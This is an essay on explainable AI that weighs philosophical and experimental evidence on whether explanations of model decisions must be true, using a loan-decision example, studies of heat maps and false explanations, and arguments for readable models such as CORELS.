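| Account of goodness | "You need a guarantor" | True list of eighty answers |
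|---|---|---|
| Checklist of 2023 | Can pass every item | Fails on helping people understand |
| XAITK's version | Fails on accuracy | Fails on clarity and focus |
| Satisfaction scale | Good if users feel they understand | Bad if they feel lost |
| Miller's findings | Short and selective, as people like it | Not selective |
| Measured understanding | Depends on the questions | Little or no gain |
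| Schwammberger's definition | Not good | Not good |

None of these accounts counts the unreadable list as a good explanation, and they differ only on whether the false rule is one. The fourth premise therefore needs an argument that doesn't simply define "good" to include truth.

### Explanations that look right

Plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems, is the easiest kind of goodness to measure. For example, researchers ask people to mark the part of a picture that shows a bee, then calculate how much a heat map overlaps with it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that each proposed a new explanation method. Of the 181 that measured the quality of their explanations, 68 used plausibility, the most common of twelve criteria.

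Supporters of this practice say that plausible explanations are easier to understand and increase trust, and that people also judge each other's explanations by plausibility. The critique argues that a person's explanation is the wrong standard because the model may reach its output differently. It also shows that people can understand an implausible explanation. A heat map that highlights the flowers behind a bee is puzzling by itself, but with a caption that names the flowers, anyone can see that the classifier used them to identify the bee and that they were a poor basis for doing so.

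The critique also argues, less convincingly, that plausibility cannot indicate truthfulness. Researchers calculate plausibility by comparing the explanation with human opinion, and truthfulness by comparing it with the model, so according to the critique the two scores are independent once the explanation is fixed. But plausible explanations could still be truthful more often than implausible ones, for instance if most models relied on the same features as people do.

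The strongest part of the case concerns wrong outputs with plausible explanations. Suppose a loan officer is right in 70% of cases and a model in 80%. If the officer accepts the model's answer in 60% of cases, and is no likelier to accept a right answer than a wrong one, together they are right in

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%

of cases, which is worse than the model alone. An average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. The critique proves a theorem to this effect: if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, and people accept answers according to plausibility, the team can never outperform both the person and the model.

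A supporter could reply that if the model is better than the officer, convincing explanations still help by persuading the officer to accept its answers more often. According to the critique, this manipulates people and does no better than the model would alone. Even so, a convincing but false explanation can help a person do better than they would alone.

A second theorem gives the conditions for doing better than both. Explanations must be more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong. If the officer accepted 95% of the model's right answers and only 40% of its wrong ones, and was still 70% accurate on the rest, the team would be right in about 87% of cases. The critique therefore treats plausibility as a step towards a useful explanation, not the goal.

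It assumes throughout that the explanations are truthful, but its second theorem does not depend on that. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, random highlights looked sensible only when the classifier was right. Those highlights satisfy the theorem's condition even though they give no true information about the classifier. If an explanation only has to help people make better decisions to count as "good", the fourth premise is false.

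### Whether understanding requires truth

The philosopher Carl Hempel required the statements that do the explaining to be true. Páez reports the argument that dropping this requirement would mean accepting discredited theories as real explanations. For example, chemists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist.

Catherine Elgin, another philosopher, replies that science is full of "felicitous falsehoods". Her best-known example is the ideal gas law:

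PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, with R as a constant. The law treats molecules as perfectly elastic balls that take up almost no space and don't attract each other. No such molecules exist, but at low pressure and high temperature the attraction hardly matters. Students who learn the law understand gases better.

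Philosophers disagree about what such cases prove. Some require only the central claims to be true. Others accept that falsehoods help people understand but deny that those falsehoods are part of what people understand. Longo and colleagues found no consensus on which view suits explanations of AI.

Páez discusses two examples. A man believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. He doesn't understand why it burned down. An engineer uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, yet it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. Páez concludes that understanding why something happened does not always require truth. The examples also suggest which errors prevent understanding. Newton's errors are far too small to affect a bridge, while the man is wrong about the very thing he wanted to know.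 If the lender had wrongly blamed Ben's income, it would have made the same kind of error as the man.

Páez thinks true explanations of opaque models are impossible to give, because the models' calculations involve millions of interdependent values. He recommends simplified models that work like a subway map, which distorts distances but shows the right stations and connections. Such a model should fit the original well enough for its purpose, suit its users and come with a clear statement of its limits. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, similarly defends the field's practice of putting interpretability ahead of completeness and even realism.

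A solver can prove that certain features guarantee a small network's output. This is a true statement about why the output occurred, even if it doesn't describe the calculation, so it is too strong to say that true explanations are impossible. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) pose a dilemma in which an explanation of a deep network is either too complicated to use or false. They cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that every explanation of an opaque model must be wrong, since a completely correct one would duplicate the model.

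Her argument works for a description of a whole model but not for a reason for one decision. "The model approves every applicant who has a guarantor" is completely true and much shorter than the lender's rule. The dilemma still applies when even the shortest true reason is very large, as with the proved explanations that cover three quarters of a photograph.

Beisbart and Räz suggest that explanation requires truth but understanding does not. On this view, nobody can yet explain how a deep network works, but simplified models may still give people some understanding of it. They add Jonathan Kvanvig's point that a researcher who uses a false model and knows where it goes wrong need not believe anything false. They admit that their proposal fails if understanding something just means knowing an explanation of it.

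Their proposal keeps the fourth premise only by restricting the word "explanation" to true statements. A false statement could still serve the same purpose. If "you need a guarantor" gets Ben the loan, it is useful to him whatever philosophers call it.

### LIME as an idealized model

An idealization is a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses this idea to defend LIME and similar methods against the charge that they only rationalize. Critics argue that LIME can't provide much understanding because its weighted sum works quite differently from the neural network it is supposed to explain and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts that these differences exist but denies that they prevent LIME from providing much understanding.

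The lender's rule shows why an explanation need not work the same way as the program it explains. The simple points scheme described earlier gives the same decision as the lender's program for every applicant. The program doesn't add up points, but anyone who learned the scheme could predict all its decisions.

Imperfect agreement is harder to excuse. Fleisher compares LIME with a biological model of how vampire bats could have evolved to regurgitate blood for hungry companions. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false of real bats, but they remove chance and genetic mixing, so that the long-term benefit of returning favours stands out. LIME likewise ignores much of a network to bring out one pattern. In one case it revealed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

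Fleisher gives three signs that a falsehood is an idealization rather than a mistake: it simplifies the model, marks what doesn't matter, and focuses attention on the pattern of interest. When the gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, physicists understand that attraction is unimportant under the conditions where the law is used. A zero in an explanation of an AI model is a less reliable sign that a feature doesn't matter. In the lender's profit model, SHAP gave a score of zero to Ana's guarantor, even though that feature settled the prediction. Fleisher acknowledges that present methods often disagree and that people can manipulate them, and claims only that nothing in principle prevents explanation methods from succeeding.

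Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that an explanation isn't bad just because it is false, but doubts that LIME and SHAP succeed as idealizations. One of Sullivan's examples is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the national health institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The assumption overstated farms' share of the pollution, which was what people were arguing about, and the institute later removed it. The gas law, by contrast, distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

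Sullivan proposes three ways to test whether an explanation distorts only what makes no difference. Let b be the opaque model and e the simplified one:

1. *Map*: e(x) = b(x) for every input x.
2. *Elimination*: b gives the same output if someone removes any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
3. *Probability*: a rule such as one of these holds with a probability above some threshold t.

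"You need a guarantor" fails the first test because it is wrong about one of the eight kinds of applicant. If all eight kinds are equally likely, it passes a probability test with a threshold of 0.8, although Sullivan suspects that this threshold is too low. It also passes the elimination test for Ben, because taking away his steady income changes nothing and he has no clean record to take away.

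A solver would catch the error because it also checks the case where Ben has a clean record, and the model then approves him. Sullivan knew of no experimental test for elimination, but Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had been applying this stricter test to heuristic explanations since 2019. Many of LIME's explanations failed the test, though few of SHAP's did, even when the solver excluded people who could not exist. By Sullivan's standard, the explanations that failed left out something that made a difference.

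Sullivan also considers combining several imperfect explanation methods, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. This might suit an engineer auditing an AI model, but someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once can confuse ordinary users.

### Who knows where the explanation is false

Sullivan notes that the gas law works so well because its users generally know enough physics to see where it idealizes. They know that it fails at high pressure, and they have a more accurate equation for those cases. Ben doesn't know that "you need a guarantor" is a simplification or which applicants it is wrong about. He believes it, unlike Kvanvig's researcher, who uses a falsehood without believing it.

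Fleisher could answer that scientists are often in a similar position. They know about the evolution of bats only through their models, which they trust because the predictions succeed. But the comparison supports a stricter standard for AI, because a bank can run its model on as many invented applicants as it likes, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of bats. The bank can always measure how often a simplified explanation is wrong, and if the model is small enough, it can prove which inputs the explanation gets wrong.

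The analogy is also imperfect because physicists have tested the gas law against gases, while testers usually compare LIME's weighted sum only with another model. Oh and Jin think that even a perfect explanation of a perfect model yields only a hypothesis about the world. They allow that an idealized explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work. But even a suggestion needs outside support, such as an established theory or an experiment, before scientists should take it seriously. This limits what a doctor can learn about a disease from an explanation of a diagnostic model. It matters less to Ben, who wants to know about the lender's model itself.

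### Reasons and advice

Whether a falsehood is harmless also depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a lender refused a woman a loan mainly because of her sex. Advice on how to get a loan next time would not mention her sex, since she can't be expected to change it, and the advice might still work. But if it were presented as the reason for the refusal, it would hide the discrimination. Sullivan has therefore suggested calling such advice a recommendation, so that nobody mistakes it for the reason.

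Fleisher makes a similar distinction, which defenders of proof could use. People who lose a loan, a job or their freedom are owed the true reasons for the decision. If a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low but rejected her for another reason, it has not respected her right to an explanation, even if she learned something from what it told her.

So the fourth premise is largely right about the reasons given for high-stakes decisions about people. It is wrong about explanations in general, because false ones can help people predict a system, use it or decide when to rely on it. Advice has to work, but it doesn't have to be a complete or even accurate account of the decision.

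The lender could have told Ben something true that was just as easy to remember. "If you find a guarantor, we will approve your loan" contains everything that was useful in the false version, "you need a guarantor". Many other helpful falsehoods may also be useful because of something true in them. The picture of humans descending from apes, for example, is useful because humans and apes are related. With a large network, though, perhaps nobody knows which part of a helpful explanation is true.

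### A simple rule with a proved limit

A lender could also keep the simple rule and state where it fails: "We lend to people who have a guarantor. The only exceptions are applicants with a steady income and a clean record, who don't need one." Together, the two sentences are true, so Hempel could accept them. The first is still the kind of useful simplification that Elgin defends, and the second tells Ben where the rule fails, as a physicist knows where the gas law fails.

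For a model this small, listing the exceptions makes the simple rule fully correct. For a larger one, the list might be as unreadable as the model, and the lender would have to prove something weaker, such as that the rule is right for at least 95% of a stated group of applicants. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran's limit on the error of a weighted explanation is a result of this type, though it is useful mainly for applicants similar to the one in question.

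A percentage makes the whole statement true, which matters to the philosophers, but it doesn't tell Ben whether he is one of the exceptions. The lender can easily check whether the rule and the model agree on his application, but agreement isn't enough either. "You need a guarantor" correctly predicts his refusal, yet it leaves out that a clean record would have got him the loan. Sullivan makes the same objection to probabilistic tests in general, arguing that they may suit someone looking for faults in a model, but that a person asking about a decision wants the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

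A proved limit is therefore most useful if recipients can tell from it whether their own case may be an exception. "This rule may not hold if your record is clean" would help Ben more than "this rule is 95% accurate", even though it is less precise. He would also have to remember it. Physics students learn the limits of the gas law over months of lessons and exercises, but Ben gets one letter, and if he takes in only its first sentence, he will believe the same falsehood as before.

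## Whether more correct explanations help people

If a bank replaced mostly correct explanations with entirely correct ones, its customers might understand its decisions better, or they might not notice any difference. Most experiments on this question have compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, or one explanation method with another, but a recent experiment varied correctness by degrees.

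### Four levels of correctness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people jagged curves and asked them to predict whether an AI would assign each one to class A or class B. The researchers made each curve from a line that wandered up and down at random, adding a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The added peak or valley took up 30 of the curve's 200 points and could appear anywhere. The random line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could hardly find the added one without help.

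A heat map provided this help by highlighting the stretch of the curve that decided the class. It didn't show whether that stretch held a peak or a valley, and nobody told the participants the rule, so they had to work it out from the highlighted part.

The researchers fixed every answer in advance instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would highlight. They made explanations less correct by sliding the highlight sideways until only 85, 70 or 55% of it covered the part of the curve that determined the answer. Each person saw heat maps at only one level of correctness, first for 20 curves with feedback after each prediction, then for 20 test curves without feedback. Predicting an AI's outputs from its explanations is called forward simulation, and guessing gives the right answer about half the time.

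| Correctness of the heat maps | People | Average accuracy in the test | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The effect at 70% seems large, given that the highlight was only about nine points out of place, less than a twentieth of the width of the graph, and still covered most of the peak or valley. But when a highlight cuts off one side of a peak, the highlighted part may look like a slope, which could have led people to the wrong rule.

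The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower at 85%, but the margin of error ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The researchers had chosen 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20 predictions, as a difference that would matter. The data were consistent with a loss that large and also with no loss.

People's accuracy barely changed between the 70% and 55% levels. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler possibility is that accuracy had almost no room to fall, because at 70% people were already only 4.4 points better than guessing. A steady decline that stops at the level of guessing would look much the same. The first two drops, of 6.6 and 8.1 points, are also similar enough to fit a steady decline, and the researchers accept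 that four levels are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

### People who learned and people who did not

The 51 people who saw fully correct heat maps averaged 69.0% accuracy, but they fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one near chance. Of these people, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

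Some participants predicted the AI well but could not correctly describe what it did. After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heat maps named the peaks and valleys, and 12 of those 14 were among the 23 good predictors. Of the other good predictors, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. They may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, which is hard to do for an abstract curve. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heat map, saying for example that the AI looked at the "hot" areas.

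People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, whose predictions were little better than guesses, 40% and 37% still agreed. These ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct, and in most other cases hardly at all. A bank that relied on a satisfaction survey could easily miss that its explanations were misleading people.

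The experiment gives unusually clear evidence because participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject. However, it covers only one form of explanation, one simple rule and one kind of error. Real heat maps may be wrong in other ways, such as highlighting scattered irrelevant points. Every group also received some explanation, so the results cannot show whether the poor heat maps were useless or distracted people from the right part of the curve. The imaginary AI was always right about the class, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the curves. With real models, an explanation can be correct about the model but wrong about the data.

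### Plainly wrong explanations

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify twelve birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The researchers chose the birds so that the AI was right about six and wrong about six. In each half, three explanations were correct and three were not. For some participants, the explanation was a short description. An incorrect one for a cerulean warbler mentioned a grey head, which that species doesn't have. Others saw the three training pictures most similar to the bird, which counted as an incorrect explanation if at least two showed a different species from the one the AI had named.

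Non-experts named fewer birds correctly when the explanations were incorrect. Their accuracy was about 49% in both groups with correct explanations, almost the same as the AI's 50%, but fell to 37% in one group and 43% in the other with incorrect ones. The similar pictures had the clearer effect. Non-experts who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right answer in 91% of cases when the pictures matched that answer, but in only 65% when they did not.

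A false explanation can also make correct advice less helpful, even when people could check the advice themselves. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked out the word "flowers" as the odd one out, but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers. Students gave significantly fewer right answers when the chatbot's right answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a sound one. Their confidence was not significantly lower, so they probably didn't notice the problem. The experiment was small, and the two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference.

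False explanations might do more lasting harm if people learn from them. To test this, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. During the main task, a quarter of the participants worked alone. The rest received answers from the language model GPT-4o, with a correct explanation, an incorrect one or none. The researchers made sure the answers were always right. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help.

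| Help during the main task | Accuracy with this help | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

During the main task, people with incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people with correct ones. They also scored about nine points lower later, but that difference was not significant. Spitzer and colleagues write of a "misinformation effect" that impairs people's later ability to do the task, but this claim goes further than their planned comparisons support. When the help ended, accuracy fell by about 23 points both for people who had read incorrect explanations and for people who had read none. The participants' own descriptions of the three styles are better evidence of harm. People who had read incorrect explanations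 described the styles significantly less accurately than people who had seen only the AI's answers.

### Correct about the birds or correct about the AI

None of these three experiments tested whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they reported how the AI had reached its answer. A proof would establish faithfulness. Morrison and colleagues instead called a description correct if it matched a field guide's account of the species that the AI had named. The incorrect explanations of the buildings mentioned features of the wrong style.

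The similar pictures show how much the two standards can differ. A program selected them by comparing features that software had extracted from the images, regardless of species. If the AI said "Nashville warbler" and the three nearest pictures showed three other species, the pictures were incorrect by the researchers' definition. But they may have accurately shown that the AI's evidence was mixed.

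Experts seem to have used them in this way. When experts had identified the bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, the experts kept their own answer 57% of the time if the three pictures did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did. Matching pictures made wrong answers more convincing, but Morrison and colleagues found no such effect for the written descriptions.

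An explanation can be proved correct and still mislead people, which is a problem for the argument for proof. Suppose a solver proves that certain markings guarantee that the AI will answer "Nashville warbler", but the bird is another species. The explanation is correct about the AI, but a birdwatcher who sees those markings in the photograph may become more confident in the wrong answer. Whether the proof helps depends on whether the birdwatcher knows that other species have the same markings. The experiments on false explanations are good evidence that such explanations can mislead people about a subject, but only indirect evidence that unfaithful explanations mislead them about a model.

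### Methods with better scores

Some methods get higher faithfulness scores than others, so researchers can check whether those methods also help people more. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people and six methods of producing heat maps. Participants studied pictures with a classifier's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its outputs for new pictures without heat maps. One comparison group never saw heat maps, and another saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture but contained no information about the classifier.

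There were three tasks. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. In the third, it had mislabelled half of the pictures, and participants had to learn when it went wrong. Each task had three rounds, and the table shows how often participants predicted correctly in the final round.

| Task | No heat map | Uninformative map | Six methods, lowest to highest |
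|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9% to 84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5% to 86.3% |
| The classifier's mistakes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% to 62.6% |

Grad-CAM, a popular method that computes its heat maps from a network's internal values, was the best of the six for huskies and wolves and the worst for the classifier's mistakes. So a method that is very useful for one purpose can be useless for another. None of the faithfulness measures that Colin and colleagues tested predicted which methods would help. The complexity of the heat maps and the difficulty of telling what a highlighted area was supposed to show were better guides to where they would fail. A heat map that highlights the snow behind a wolf is easy to interpret, but one that highlights the middle of a leaf doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the veins, the colour or the texture.

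*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports an experiment in which 320 non-experts judged whether a classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw three similar pictures from the training data. With everyday objects, people with no explanation were right 72.4% of the time, people with a Grad-CAM heat map 72.6%, and people with similar pictures 76.1%. With dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, the similar pictures lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, and one kind of heat map lowered it to 56.7%.

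The researchers also included a heat map from a program that marks the main object in a picture without using any information about the classifier. At 72.1% and 61.7% in the two tasks, it did about as well as Grad-CAM, which is computed from the classifier's own values. The information Grad-CAM gave about the classifier can therefore hardly have helped people.

Nguyen and colleagues report that automatic scores correlated poorly with people's accuracy. These scores measure how well a heat map overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object, so they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The poor correlation therefore doesn't show whether more faithful heat maps help people, although other researchers cite it as evidence that they don't.

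A third comparison, by Kares and colleagues, covered three heat-map methods. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, mathematical measures, people's ratings and people's performance gave different results for which method was best. Baer and colleagues also point out that, in all such comparisons, the methods differ in the look and complexity of their heat maps as well as in correctness, and their scores often differ only slightly. These other differences could easily hide a small benefit from correctness. Since the mathematical measures often conflict with each other too, a poor correlation with human performance may also mean that the measures capture correctness badly.

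### Explanations that only raise trust

An explanation may change how much people rely on an AI without teaching them anything. Cabitza and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eiband and colleagues tested "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no relevant information. For example, a lender might write, "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria." People trusted a system with such explanations about as much as one with real explanations.

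In the study of architectural styles, trust in the AI was slightly higher with correct explanations (48.8% of the maximum) and incorrect ones (47.1%) than with answers alone (44.7%). The researchers did not report whether these differences were statistically significant. If trust rises equally with true and false explanations, it is not warranted as *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* defines the term.

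More trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found that people decided more accurately with an AI's predictions than without them, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding explanations made a difference. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly improve this ability. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes another experiment in which explanations led people to accept an AI's suggestions without necessarily improving the results.

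Not every explanation wins people over. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning from losing songs in the Eurovision Song Contest. People given "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but not faithful, were less likely to follow the AI than people given no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuition. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which nonsensical explanations reduced trust, and others in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers. People may be easier to sway on subjects they have no opinion about.

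### How much correctness people need

An explanation can be correct and still not help people. Many people learned nothing from perfect heat maps, and there is more evidence from an experiment in which people had to catch faulty models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. The testers saw a classifier's labels for pictures of dogs, along with heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the company should sell it.

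One classifier relied on the background instead of the dog, and the heat maps showed this. Most testers noticed that the heat maps did not highlight what they had expected, but they did not firmly reject the classifier. With two of the three heat-map methods, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound classifier. With the third method, both had a median of 3. Testers rejected other faulty classifiers more decisively, mainly because the labels were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that most people know something about dogs, and that testers might rely less on the labels when the subject is unfamiliar.

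Whether an explanation needs to be correct depends on what it is for. People who had to predict what the imaginary AI would do from its heat maps needed the maps to be mostly correct. People who sorted buildings with correct answers and false explanations still did far better than people who worked alone, because they could follow the answers and ignore the explanations.

The experiments support avoiding large errors much more clearly than removing the last small ones. Proof differs most from other methods near 100% correctness, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The percentages in that experiment also can't be compared directly with the error rates of heuristic methods, because at 85% correctness every heat map was slightly wrong. In a check of SHAP with solvers, by contrast, about 5% of its explanations for one kind of model were wrong, and the other 95% guaranteed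 the output. An applicant who gets one of the wrong explanations may be badly misled. Because most applicants would notice nothing, an average over all of them could make the harm to that applicant look unimportant.

### The experiment that would test the claim directly

These experiments gave people heat maps, example pictures and sentences, but no abductive explanations. An abductive explanation states a rule, whereas even a heat map that is 100% correct leaves people to work out the rule themselves. People might understand abductive explanations much better, or they might be unable to follow a rule with nine conditions when they could follow a rough one with two. A direct test would give one group proved explanations, another explanations from Anchors and a third none, all for the same model, and then ask everyone to predict the model's decisions about new applicants.

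The choice of questions would matter a great deal. When Ben predicted the decisions for all eight kinds of applicant, he got seven right by using the false rule that everyone needs a guarantor. The proved explanation of his refusal, "bad record and no guarantor", determines the decision for only two of the eight. If he guesses the other six, he will get five right in total on average. If he also learns that Ana's guarantor was enough for her approval, he can be sure of six and will guess one of the remaining two correctly on average, for an average total of seven.

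Ben now gets the same score with either the two proved explanations or the false rule. The proved explanations let him tell which two predictions are guesses, whereas with the false rule he is confident about all eight, including the one that is wrong. Counting only right predictions would miss this difference, so experimenters should also ask people how sure they are of each answer.

Such an experiment would not need a large model, and for loan decisions a solver could compute the proved explanations in advance. It could also be inexpensive. Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in all.

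## Other grounds for trust, and what the law asks for

People often trust things without an explanation that has been proved correct. A patient may take a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, and an applicant may trust a lender that publishes its lending rule. These cases count against the fifth premise of the argument for proof, that nothing else gives enough ground for trust.

The first premise, that people act on explanations, depends on who receives them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey in which organisations often used explanations only internally, to find faults in their models. A wrong explanation is more dangerous to Ben than to engineers, because they can test what it suggests before acting on it and he can't.

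### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A program called CORELS produced a model that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is

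- male and 18 to 20 years old,
- 21 to 23 years old with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check the result by hand, and there are fewer entries to get wrong. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with only age, sex and prior offences.

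CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. For the Florida data, the program took less than a minute to find a list that no other list could beat by this measure. So proof has a role here too, but it applies to the choice of model, not to the reasons for each decision.

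Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more from being able to read the results and correct the data. Later evidence is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be interpretable beat simpler readable models on nearly every dataset.

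The best result comes from *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), whose model came within 0.2% of its opaque counterpart's accuracy over 55 datasets. Each output is an average of past cases' outcomes, with weights that people can inspect. Ben could see which earlier borrowers counted most in his case, but not why the model rated them as similar to him, because a neural network still computes the similarity. "Interpretable" now covers models that nobody could check by hand, and their accuracy is little evidence of how well three rules would do.

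Readable models also take effort to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. Rudin thinks readable models are worth the effort, since a flawed decision about someone's liberty matters more than an analyst's time.

Supporters of proof object that even readable models need explaining. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev noted that often over 80% of a decision tree's paths contain unnecessary conditions. In the lender's tree, for example, Ben's path is "no guarantor, steady income, bad record". His income made no difference, but if someone read him the path, he might think it had counted against him.

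*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives figures that make the objection look weaker. With two programs for learning trees, an average of 32.1% and 46.9% of paths contained at least one unnecessary condition, and the share exceeded 85% only for some trees. Deep trees were much worse. In one tree for a thyroid dataset, a path had 40 conditions although five or six were enough. But with one of the programs, removing the unnecessary conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds to learn each tree. The objection is only that unnecessary conditions can make an explanation too long for people to take in, as Marques-Silva grants.

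A lender that uses a small decision tree can therefore prove its explanations correct with almost no extra work. Its customers hardly need the proofs, because they can check any stated reason against the published tree. The fifth premise fails in such cases, but it could still hold for photographs, where readable models are much harder to define.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a stricter version that requires anyone using an opaque model to prove that no such alternative exists. This requirement seems impossible to meet, since Rudin says that "interpretable" has no single definition. Her weaker proposal is more practical. It would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models were on the same task.

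### A tested record

The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine relies on explanations less often than people think. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, because experience had shown that it worked. In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had defended a similar view of computer simulations. They argued that people may trust a simulation's results if the process that produces them is reliable, and that people can show that it is through testing, past successes and expert judgement. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the idea to medical AI in 2021.

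Annika Schuster and Florian Boge object in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that it is unclear when the evidence is sufficient and sufficiently diverse. We can use statistics to determine how much evidence is sufficient. If a system makes no mistakes in n randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. A hospital that wants fewer than one error in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

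Diversity is harder to judge. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that responded to the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Thousands more images from the same hospital might not have revealed this, and the network could have failed when the hospital bought new equipment. She thinks even an explanation of an opaque model would have exposed the problem. Explanations can therefore help people find where a good record will stop predicting performance. Defenders of testing can reply that trials at several hospitals would also have found the problem, and that drugs need such trials too.

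The comparison with drugs works less well for lenders. A trial records what happens to patients with and without the drug, but a lender never learns whether Ben would have repaid the loan it refused him. Its repayment records cover only the people it approved. To find out about the others, it would have to lend to some applicants the model rejects.

Even a perfect record can establish only part of what people want to know. Oh and Jin agree with Durán that reliability can justify believing a model's predictions without knowing how it reaches them, but deny that it justifies claims about mechanisms. Reliability also doesn't reveal the reasons for a particular decision. A doctor has good grounds to use a diagnostic model that has proved accurate on patients like hers, but Ben could know that the lender's model is right 99% of the time and still not know what to correct in his application.

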